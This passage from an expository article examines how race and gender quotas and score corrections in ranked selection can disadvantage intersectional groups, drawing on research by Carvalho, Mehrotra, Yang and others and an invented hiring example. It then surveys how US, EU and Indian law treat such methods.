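Checking the causal paths would have prevented the mistake. The direct path from gender favours women, and the illegitimate path runs through childcare. A quota for people with childcare duties would raise the selection rate for men with those duties from 2.2% to about 10%. But the selector would need to know who has such duties, and the paradox arises when the selector doesn't know about the second attribute or ignores it.

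### Evidence for the paradox in real data

The 2020 paper also looked for the paradox in four datasets:

| Data | Ranked by | Correction | Underrepresented group that loses places |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,751 Russian students | Reading score in the PISA test | Quota for students from outside large cities | Poorer students from outside large cities |
| 5,779 employees of the City of Chicago | Hourly wage | Quota for women | Men who work part-time |
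| 80,210 scientists | Citations | Quota for women | Men at institutions outside the US |
| COMPAS defendants | Risk score for violence | Correction for gender | Men who are not African American |

In the wage and citation data, the losing group is on the side the quota takes places from, as the model predicts. A weakness of these results is that Smirnov and colleagues inferred gender from first names, which they acknowledge is less accurate for people from non-Western backgrounds.

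Only the school data show the worst-off group losing places, and that result is puzzling. A quota that gives more places to students from outside large cities lowers the score they all need, so the poorer ones should not lose. The COMPAS passage is also inconsistent, since it first gives race as the attribute to correct and then describes a correction for gender. A place near the top of that ranking is bad for a defendant, so the group that loses places benefits.

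The published version, *Quota-based debiasing can decrease representation of the most under-represented groups* (2021), keeps the model but drops all four datasets. It cites one real case of the weaker effect, in which election quotas for minorities raised the representation of minority women but could lower that of majority women, who were already underrepresented. The stronger claim, that a quota can hurt the worst-off group, therefore rests on the model.

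### Separate quotas for race and gender

A company worried about such side effects might set a quota for each attribute. But separate quotas fix only the totals. With eight vacancies, the moving company can hire exactly four women and four Black employees in five ways:

| Black women | Black men | White women | White men | Highest total Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 428 |
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 464 |
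| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 472 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 462 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 430 |

Every row meets both quotas, including the first, where the company hires no Black women, and the last, where it hires no Black men or White women.

A company that maximises total Y would hire two people from each group, the same eight as under an intersectional quota. This happens because the scoring rule deducts as many points from a Black woman as it does from a Black man and a White woman combined. If the rule took a further 10 points from each Black woman, the totals for hiring zero to four Black women would be 428, 454, 452, 432 and 390. The company would then hire only one Black woman and still meet both quotas.

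### Separate bonus points

The economics paper *Affirmative Action with Multidimensional Identities*, by Carvalho, Pradelski and Williams, studies the same problem for bonus points. It considers a selector who adjusts scores for each attribute separately and accepts everyone above a common threshold, so a Black woman gets both the bonus for women and the bonus for Black applicants.

In the moving company example, a bonus of 14 points for women and 7 for Black applicants puts exactly two people from each of the four groups defined by race and sex in the top eight. If Black women lost a further 10 points, no pair of bonuses could do this. The selector controls only three numbers (two bonuses and a threshold) but must give four groups the right share. Bonuses can achieve this only if the racial gap at the cutoff is the same for women as for men. In a small pool the two gaps can differ somewhat,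 but in a large population they have to be equal.

Carvalho and colleagues proved that for almost all distributions of scores, no set of separate adjustments for each attribute gives every intersectional group its proportional share. Their proof covers a broad range of adjustments, including ones that multiply scores instead of adding points. It also applies to any other achievable set of targets, and to a model in which people decide whether to acquire skills after seeing what the policy offers them. Taking the same share of top scorers from each intersectional group solves the problem.

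One of their examples shows how misleading the totals can be. Ten per cent of applicants are Black, half of each race are women, and the selector accepts half of everyone. Average scores are 1 for White men, 0.25 for Black men and 0 for women of both races, with a standard deviation of 1. A bonus of 0.925 for women and 0.375 for Black applicants makes the totals for race and gender proportional:

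| Group | Accepted without bonuses | Accepted with bonuses |
|---|---|---|
| White men | 71% | 52% |
| Black men | 42% | 37% |
| White women | 32% | 49% |
| Black women | 32% | 63% |

Black men receive a bonus and still lose, because the bonus for women raises the threshold by more than Black men gain. An organisation that reported only race and gender totals would see no problem. Carvalho and colleagues believe that most organisations do report diversity this way, although they know of no systematic evidence.

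Something similar seems to have happened in politics. Carvalho and colleagues cite research on Belgium and the Netherlands, where separate quotas for women and ethnic minorities led parties to select more minority women than minority men. A minority woman counts towards both quotas, so party leaders who have to meet them have a reason to select her. In the Dutch parliament of 2013, White men and minority women were overrepresented, while White women and minority men were underrepresented. Carvalho and colleagues proved that when representation starts out this way, adjusting for gender and ethnicity separately cannot bring all four groups closer to their proper shares.

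### How much quality is lost?

Mehrotra and colleagues measured how much latent quality is lost under separate quotas. They extended the bias model from the previous section to people who belong to several groups. In their model, if a committee multiplies women's quality by 0.9 and Black applicants' quality by 0.8, it multiplies a Black woman's by 0.72. Latent quality has the same distribution in every group, and the selector sets a minimum number of places for women and another for Black applicants.

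They show that the best separate minimums may recover at most 8/9 of the quality an unbiased committee would get. This happens when the four groups are equally large, the committee selects half the applicants, quality is evenly spread between 0 and 1, and the bias is so extreme that the committee sees almost no value in anyone but White men.

A proportional quota does even worse in this case. It requires half the places to go to women and half to Black applicants. The committee fills half the places with every White man, so it can meet both minimums only by giving the other half to every Black woman, which leaves no room for Black men or White women. The average quality of those selected is 0.5, while an unbiased committee would reach 0.75.

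Lower minimums work better here. If the committee guarantees women and Black applicants a third of the places each, it still takes every White man and the best third of every other group. Average quality is then 0.67, or 8/9 of 0.75.

The 8/9 figure is of little use for judging ordinary bias, because the formula behind it gives a useful limit only when the committee cuts the scores of both groups by more than about 93%. If the committee only halves them, and so quarters the scores of Black women, suitable separate minimums lose less than half a percent of quality in the same setting. The loss also shrinks when the committee selects very few applicants or nearly all of them. Mehrotra and colleagues don't know whether 8/9 is the lowest possible figure in their example, though they suspect it is.

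Mehrotra and colleagues also proved that a minimum for each intersectional group, set close to the group's share of the pool, recovers almost all the quality if the pool is large enough. As with a single group, the selector doesn't need to know how strong the bias is, but quality must have the same distribution in every group. They call that assumption critical and possibly unrealistic.

Separate minimums are enough when the penalty for belonging to both groups equals the sum of the two individual penalties. This matches what happened in the moving company's pool. The selector can therefore check the combined effect in the causal model, the term m in the equation for Y. Quotas on single attributes may be enough if m is close to zero, but Black women need their own target if they face a substantial extra penalty.

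Some evidence suggests that real penalties combine. Mehrotra and colleagues cite a study of fellowship applications in Sweden. Reviewers scored women with no ties to the committee significantly lower than both women with ties and men without them, so neither gender nor connections alone explained the difference.

Carvalho and colleagues point out that a different kind of separate adjustment could work in Mehrotra and colleagues' model. If a committee halves women's scores, doubling them undoes the bias, and the same works for race. But the selector would have to know the size of each bias, which the intersectional minimums don't require.

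### Passing over the best people in a group

Separate quotas can also be unfair within a group. Yang, Gkatzelis and Stoyanovich (2019), in *Balanced Ranking with Diversity Constraints*, give the example of a four-person committee that must have two men, two women and at least one White, one Black and one Asian member. The 12 candidates have these scores:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| White | 99, 98 | 96, 95 |
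| Black | 91, 91 | 90, 89 |
| Asian | 87, 87 | 86, 83 |

The highest-scoring committee that meets the quotas consists of the two White men, the Black woman with 90 and the Asian woman with 86, for a total score of 373. It includes the best White candidates and the best men but leaves out the two best women, the two best Black candidates and the two best Asian candidates.

A fairer committee would have a total score of 372, one point lower. It consists of the White man with 99, the White woman with 96, a Black man with 91 and the Asian woman with 86. It includes the best man, the best woman, the best White candidate and one of the two best Black candidates, but still leaves out the best Asian candidates.

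The problem arises because one person can fill two quotas. Selecting a Black woman meets a requirement for race and one for gender, which can free a place for a high-scoring White man. The selector therefore has a reason to prefer a weaker candidate who counts toward both quotas to a stronger one who counts toward only one. The stronger candidates passed over this way generally belong to the groups with the lowest scores, which are often the ones the quotas are meant to help.

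The 2019 paper tested this on 5,110 people from the US medical survey, with quotas for eight racial groups and two age groups in every prefix of the list. For some groups, the lowest score among those selected was less than a tenth of the highest score among those left out. Young people and American Indians fared worst. The same pattern appeared in a ranking of 51 computer science departments, where small departments and those in southern regions fared worst.

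The proposed remedy adds a minimum level of fairness within each group. A program first raises the level for the worst-treated group as far as possible, then does the same for the next worst, and so on. This made the treatment of different groups more even, although White people in the medical data did considerably worse than before. The quotas themselves were much more expensive than the remedy:

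| Data | Utility lost to the quotas | Further loss from balancing |
|---|---|---|
| Medical survey, top 20 to 100 | 28–34% | 1–7% |
| Computer science departments, top 8 to 16 | 11–20% | 0–9% |

An intersectional quota avoids part of this problem. Because it takes the highest scorers from each intersectional group, a Black woman can never lose her place to a lower-scoring Black woman. But a Black woman can still take the place of a higher-scoring Black man, as happens to BM3 when the moving company has eight vacancies.

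### The limits of intersectional quotas

Despite this evidence, most fair ranking methods still consider only one attribute at a time, according to *A Tutorial On Intersectionality in Fair Rankings* (2025). But some recent work, such as Cai's COMPAS tests, sets a separate target for an intersectional group. There are also practical reasons not to divide a pool into ever smaller groups.

Five yes-or-no attributes produce 32 groups. If these were equally large and a company had 50 vacancies, each group's share would be about 1.6 places. Rounding down would guarantee each group one place and leave the other 18, more than a third of the total, to the uncorrected scores. The committee in the previous example has four places and six race-and-gender groups, so it can't include a member of every group.

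Small groups are also more subject to chance. Their best members may happen to be unusually strong or weak, and an exact quota requires selecting them either way. Mehrotra and colleagues therefore propose minimums slightly above the proportional number for small groups and slightly below it for large ones. In their published paper, Smirnov and colleagues warn that some groups become too small for any meaningful correction.

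The selector also needs to know which group each person belongs to. Organisations often don't have this information, and official statistics don't provide it. According to Mehrotra and colleagues, the US Census Bureau and similar bodies mostly report figures for one attribute at a time. A selector can't calculate an intersectional group's share without knowing the group's size.

Errors in the labels do more damage as groups get smaller. Suppose 10% of applicants are Black and half are women, and a company's records get race and gender wrong 5% of the time each. More than a third of the people recorded as Black women would then belong to another group, mostly because there are so many White applicants to misclassify. The quota takes the highest scorers with that label. If White people and men score higher, the mislabeled applicants will get an even larger share of the places meant for Black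 women.

When a trait varies by degree, a quota with a single cutoff can fail to help the people who most need it. In Yang and colleagues' simulation with age, the share selected in the original ranking fell sharply at around age 50. A quota for everyone aged 45 or over would mostly select people just past the cutoff and do little for those aged 60. Adding age bands would help them but would multiply the number of groups.

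An intersectional quota also usually lowers the total observed score more than a quota on race or gender alone. If it is exactly proportional, any selection that satisfies it also satisfies proportional quotas on race and on gender, so its total can't exceed the best total under either of those quotas. In the moving company example, it lowers the total Y more than either single-attribute quota at both cutoffs.

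Looser targets reduce these costs. *Intersectional Affirmative Action Policies for Top-k Candidates Selection* (Barnabò, Castillo and colleagues, 2020) weighs the gaps between groups against the total score instead of requiring exact numbers. But loose targets for small groups can add up to a large gap for the bigger group they form. If four equally large groups, two of them made up of women, may each have between 20% and 30% of the places, women could end up with only 40% in total.

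*MANI-Rank* (2022) addresses this by limiting the gap for each attribute and for the intersection at the same time. The method combines several people's rankings into one, such as when a committee awards scholarships. It measures how often members of a group rank above people from other groups, and 50% counts as fair. In its experiments, only an explicit limit guaranteed protection for an attribute or intersection. The user sets one limit per attribute instead of one per group, which keeps the number of choices manageable. Some limits can be stricter than others.

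No method can determine which attributes a quota should cover. The law limits which ones an employer may use, but it doesn't establish which ones matter. Carvalho and colleagues worry that if the choice is left to politics, demand for new categories may never end. People may also misstate their identity when a place depends on it, and quotas may reinforce the divisions they are meant to overcome.

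## Which of the two does the law allow?

An American employer that ranks applicants by test score can rarely use either method for race or sex. In 1991 Congress banned adjusting employment test scores by group, as a causal correction does, and giving each group its own cutoff, as a quota does. European Union law lets employers prefer the under-represented sex when candidates are equally qualified. India's constitution lets governments reserve public jobs for disadvantaged castes and tribes.

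### The ban on adjusting test scores

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 is the main US law against discrimination at work. Section 703(l), which Congress added in 1991, bars employers from adjusting the scores of "employment related tests", using different cutoffs for them or otherwise altering their results on the basis of race, color, religion, sex or national origin (U.S. Code, 2011).

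The ban grew out of a dispute over a federal aptitude test, which the Department of Labor used to refer people to jobs. The department converted each raw score into a percentile within the candidate's racial group. *Is Algorithmic Affirmative Action Legal?* (Bent, 2020) gives the example of a raw score of 300, which might put a White candidate at the 45th percentile and a Black candidate at the 83rd. Ranking candidates by these percentiles amounts to a proportional quota, so the practice was both a score adjustment and a quota. A National Academies committee recommended continuing score adjustments, possibly in this form, but Congress ended them.

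Courts have since interpreted the ban in ways that cover both methods. In *Chicago Firefighters Local 2 v. City of Chicago* (2001), a federal appeals court gave examples of banned adjustments, including equalising the average scores of racial groups and adding ten points to every Black candidate's score. The moving company's causal correction is the same kind of constant shift. In *Dean v. City of Shreveport* (2006), another appeals court held that a city had used different cutoffs when it separated exam scores by race and sex, which is the first step in filling a quota. The court applied the ban even while assuming that the city had a valid affirmative action plan.

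Section 703(l) of Title VII forbids the causal correction, whatever its purpose, because the company has to use an applicant's race to know how many points to change. Two applicants with identical records then get different scores because one is Black and the other is White. A defender of the correction could reply that Title VII's test is whether someone would have fared differently but for their race, and that a corrected ranking meets this test if the causal model is right. Even then, the adjustment would violate section 703(l).

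### What counts as a test?

Bent argues that the ban doesn't cover machine-learning programs that rank people on many kinds of data. Elsewhere in Title VII, Congress used the broader term "employment practice", and in 1991 its members were debating ability tests. On this reading, an employer with a valid affirmative action plan could interview White applicants with a grade average of at least 3.0 and minority applicants with at least 2.75, because grades are not an employment test.

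The moving company can make little use of this argument for lifting, which it measures with a test. If lifting is non-resolving, the company adds ten points to every woman's test result. If lifting is resolving, the company leaves that result alone and corrects only the rest of the qualification score, which might come from interviews. The second correction is easier to defend, although an opponent could say that the company still alters the outcome of the test by changing a total that includes the test result.

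Some personnel psychologists have read the ban more narrowly. According to course notes in Portland State University's *Personnel Selection, Placement, and Classification*, an employer may take group membership into account if this makes predictions more accurate without increasing the test's adverse impact. A correction that removes measurement bias might qualify. Bent disagrees, arguing that even if a city found that its written exam predicts success for White firefighters and its field test predicts success for everyone else, it could not legally weight the two parts differently by race. Bent's reading is closer to the text of the ban, which contains no exception for accuracy.

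Courts have been more flexible about sex and physical fitness. In *Bauer v. Lynch* (2016), an appeals court accepted that the FBI could require 30 push-ups from male trainees and 14 from female trainees, because men and women differ physically and the two standards could be equally demanding. The same defence would be harder for a moving company that tests lifting, because its employees have to lift on the job, whereas the FBI was using push-ups to measure general fitness.

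The company in the invented pool knows that it deducts points for race and sex, which is itself illegal, and it can simply stop. Stopping gives the same ranking as the resolving correction without anyone having to read an applicant's race. The legal difficulty arises when the penalty is hidden in interviewers' judgements and the company can only estimate it.

### Reserving places without a test

Employers that don't rely on test scores have had more freedom to reserve places. In *United Steelworkers v. Weber* (1979), the Supreme Court allowed a company to reserve half the places in a training programme for Black workers until their share of its skilled jobs matched their share of the local workforce. In *Johnson v. Transportation Agency* (1987), the Court allowed a county to consider sex as one factor in promoting a woman who scored 73 in her interview over a man who scored 75.

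Such plans must address a marked imbalance in the workforce, must not shut other people out completely, and must not maintain a balance the employer has already reached. Bent notes that a plan with a fixed number of places may have to state that it is temporary. A permanent rule that every group gets its share of the top k would therefore be hard to defend even under these older decisions.

Universities can no longer use either method for race. In *Regents of the University of California v. Bakke* (1978), the Supreme Court struck down a medical school's practice of reserving 16 of its 100 places for minority applicants, but allowed race as one consideration among several. In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), it rejected admissions policies that considered race in that way too. A university may still consider what an applicant writes about how race affected her life, as long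 as it judges her as an individual. A causal correction for race instead applies a group's estimated disadvantage to people whose own experience the university doesn't know.

### Corrected training data and new weights

A selector could avoid reading applicants' race by correcting only the records that train the ranking program, or by changing the scoring weights for everyone. The most relevant precedent for both is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). The city of New Haven discarded the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because White candidates had done much better than Black ones. The Supreme Court held that this was unlawful racial discrimination because the city lacked a strong basis in evidence for believing that it would otherwise be liable for the exam's unequal effect.

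The written part of the exam counted for 60% of the score and the oral part for 40%. The city's side argued that a 30–70 split would have produced a more diverse result. The Court answered that changing the formula could well have violated the ban on altering scores by race. But it also said that, before anyone takes a test, an employer may consider how to design it so that people of every race have a fair opportunity.

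Timing therefore matters for Cai's method, which searches for weights that put enough members of each group in the top k. An employer that runs the search on applicants it has already scored comes close to doing what the Court warned New Haven against. It would be safer to choose the weights using past applicants and fix them before the next round opens.

Correcting only the training data has the same advantage. The employer uses the race of past applicants to correct their records, but the program then applies one formula to all new applicants, and nobody's score changes because of their race. This is a good argument that section 703(l) doesn't apply. However, a program trained on corrected records can rank uncorrected applicants badly.

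The federal government takes a stricter view of motive. *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, treats even a neutral rule as intentional discrimination if its purpose is to change the racial balance. The opinion relies partly on Justice Samuel Alito's dissent from the Supreme Court's refusal to hear a challenge to a Virginia school's admissions policy. A lower court had upheld that policy, so the point is not settled. An employer that tried to remove a measured error from its scores would have a better defence than one that adjusted the weights until it reached a target.

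### Federal policy since 2025

For decades, US law also gave employers a reason to worry about a low representation ratio. Under the disparate-impact rule, a neutral practice can be illegal if it disadvantages one group more than others and the employer can't show that it is related to the job. The Supreme Court introduced the rule in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), and Congress wrote it into Title VII in 1991. Federal guidelines treat a selection rate below four fifths of the highest group's rate as a warning sign. With eight vacancies, the moving company hires two of its eight female applicants and six of its eight male applicants. The women's selection rate is a third of the men's, so the company would have to show that its lifting test is related to the job.

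The government has largely stopped enforcing this rule. According to the law firm Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026), Executive Order 14281 directs the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, to remove disparate-impact claims from its work. In June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel went further, saying that tests are presumed to be job-related and that only a practice with no plausible connection to the job can create liability. By that standard, a lifting test for movers would easily pass.

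The EEOC then rescinded its 1979 guidelines on voluntary affirmative action. The law firm Venable's *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidelines* (2026) explains that employers can no longer defend themselves by showing that they relied on those guidelines in good faith. Bent's case for race-aware programs relies on the guidelines, so it is weaker than it was in 2020. The agency also planned to withdraw its guidelines on selection tests. According to the National Law Review, the agency's July agenda projected a final decision in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027.

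These steps don't change Title VII or bind the courts. J. J. Keller's *EEOC rescinds guidance on voluntary affirmative action plans* (2026) notes that *Weber* and *Johnson* still stand, and that rejected applicants can still bring disparate-impact claims themselves. According to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance*, former leaders of the agency dispute the Justice Department's reasoning. They object particularly to its proposed standards of evidence, and also criticise its heavy reliance on Justice Antonin Scalia's solo opinion in *Ricci*. Even so, an employer is now less likely to face federal action over a gap between groups than over an attempt to close it.

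### Age and disability

Section 703(l) doesn't mention age or disability, which other federal laws treat differently. In *General Dynamics v. Cline* (2004), the Supreme Court held that federal age-discrimination law, which protects workers aged 40 and over, doesn't stop an employer from favouring an older worker over a younger one. Yang and colleagues' correction for age would therefore face fewer legal obstacles than their correction for race. In 2008, Congress also amended the Americans with Disabilities Act so that people without a disability can't use it to sue an employer for favouring someone who has one.

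### Equal qualifications in the European Union

The Court of Justice of the European Union set its limits on preferences in a series of sex discrimination cases. In *Kalanke* (1995), the German city of Bremen gave women automatic priority over equally qualified men wherever women held fewer than half the posts. The Court rejected the rule because it was absolute and unconditional. In *Marschall* (1997), it accepted a similar rule from North Rhine-Westphalia that allowed a man to be chosen if reasons specific to him outweighed the priority given to women.

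*Abrahamsson* (2000) concerned a Swedish rule on appointing professors. Universities had to appoint a sufficiently qualified candidate of the under-represented sex over a better-qualified one of the other sex, unless the difference in qualifications was very large. The Court held that EU law doesn't allow such a rule, even for a limited number of posts.

If Y is a fair measure of qualifications, the moving company's gender quota would fail the same test. With four vacancies, the quota would have the company hire WW1, who has 59 points, over WM3, who has 63. But the company could use a quota earlier in the process. In *Badeck* (2000), the Court accepted a German rule requiring that at least as many women as men be invited to interview in fields where women were under-represented, if enough qualified women applied.

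The law is less clear about a causal correction. The correction could count as a more accurate assessment of qualifications, which the Court requires, or as an automatic bonus for one sex, which it has rejected. The Court doesn't seem to have ruled on a statistical correction. *Badeck* offers some support for changing the criteria for everyone, because the Court accepted there that employers could give credit for skills gained by caring for a family, although this would mostly benefit women.

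EU legislators built the tie-break into a 2022 directive on company boards. By 30 June 2026, large listed companies were to have the under-represented sex in at least 40% of non-executive directorships, or 33% of all directorships. A company that falls short must compare candidates by criteria it set in advance and prefer the under-represented sex when two are equally qualified, except in rare cases where weightier legal reasons favour the other candidate. So missing the target doesn't oblige a company to appoint a weaker candidate. The directive rounds to the number of seats closest to 40% without exceeding 49%, so a board with four non-executive directors needs only one woman, because two would be half.

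### Reading sensitive data

Both methods need group labels, and EU data-protection law restricts some labels more than others. Ethnic origin, health and religion are among the special categories that organisations may process only under narrow exceptions. Sex and age are not special categories, so a company faces far fewer restrictions on the data it needs to correct for gender than on the data it needs to correct for race.

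The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 adds an exception for finding and correcting bias in high-risk systems, which include software that ranks job applicants. The provider may process special categories of data if this is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough. It must restrict access to the data, document why it needs them and delete them once it has corrected the bias. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending the exception to more systems and to the organisations that use them.

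This exception suits the correction of training data, since the provider can repair the program and then delete the labels. It is a poor fit for a full causal correction because the company would need every new applicant's ethnic origin for as long as it used the system.

### Two categories at once in India

India reserves 15% of central government posts for Scheduled Castes, 7.5% for Scheduled Tribes and 27% for other disadvantaged classes, with a further 10% for poorer applicants outside those groups. These are called vertical reservations. Horizontal reservations, for groups such as women or people with disabilities, apply within them. In *Rajesh Kumar Daria* (2007), the Supreme Court of India gave the example of 30 posts for Scheduled Castes, nine of them for women. If the 30 highest-scoring candidates from those castes include fewer than nine women, other women from the same castes replace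 the lowest-scoring men until there are nine.

Unlike the quotas described so far, a vertical reservation doesn't count people toward its places if they would have got in without it. Suppose the moving company has eight vacancies, four open to everyone and four reserved for Black applicants. BM1 wins an open place on his score, so four more Black applicants get the reserved ones. The company hires five Black and three White applicants, whereas a proportional quota would give each group four.

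The hardest cases involve people who qualify under both kinds of reservation. In a police recruitment in Uttar Pradesh, the state refused to let women from disadvantaged classes compete for the open places set aside for women, although some had higher marks than the women who got them. In *Saurav Yadav* (2020), the Supreme Court ruled that those places are open to women of every category. If the moving company also sets aside half of each set of places for women, the two approaches give these results:

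| Who may take the open places for women | Open places | Places reserved for Black applicants | Loss in total Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only White women, as the state argued | WM1, WM2, WW1, WW2 | BM1, BM2, BW1, BW2 | 4.5% |
| Any woman, as the Court ruled | WM1, WM2, WW1, BW1 | BM1, BM2, BW2, BW3 | 6.7% |

The state's approach happens to select the same people as the company's intersectional quota. Under the Court's approach, BW1 takes an open place because she outscores WW2, which frees a reserved place for BW3. The company then hires three Black women and one White woman. If an applicant used a concession, such as a higher age limit, the recruitment rules can bar her from moving into an open place.
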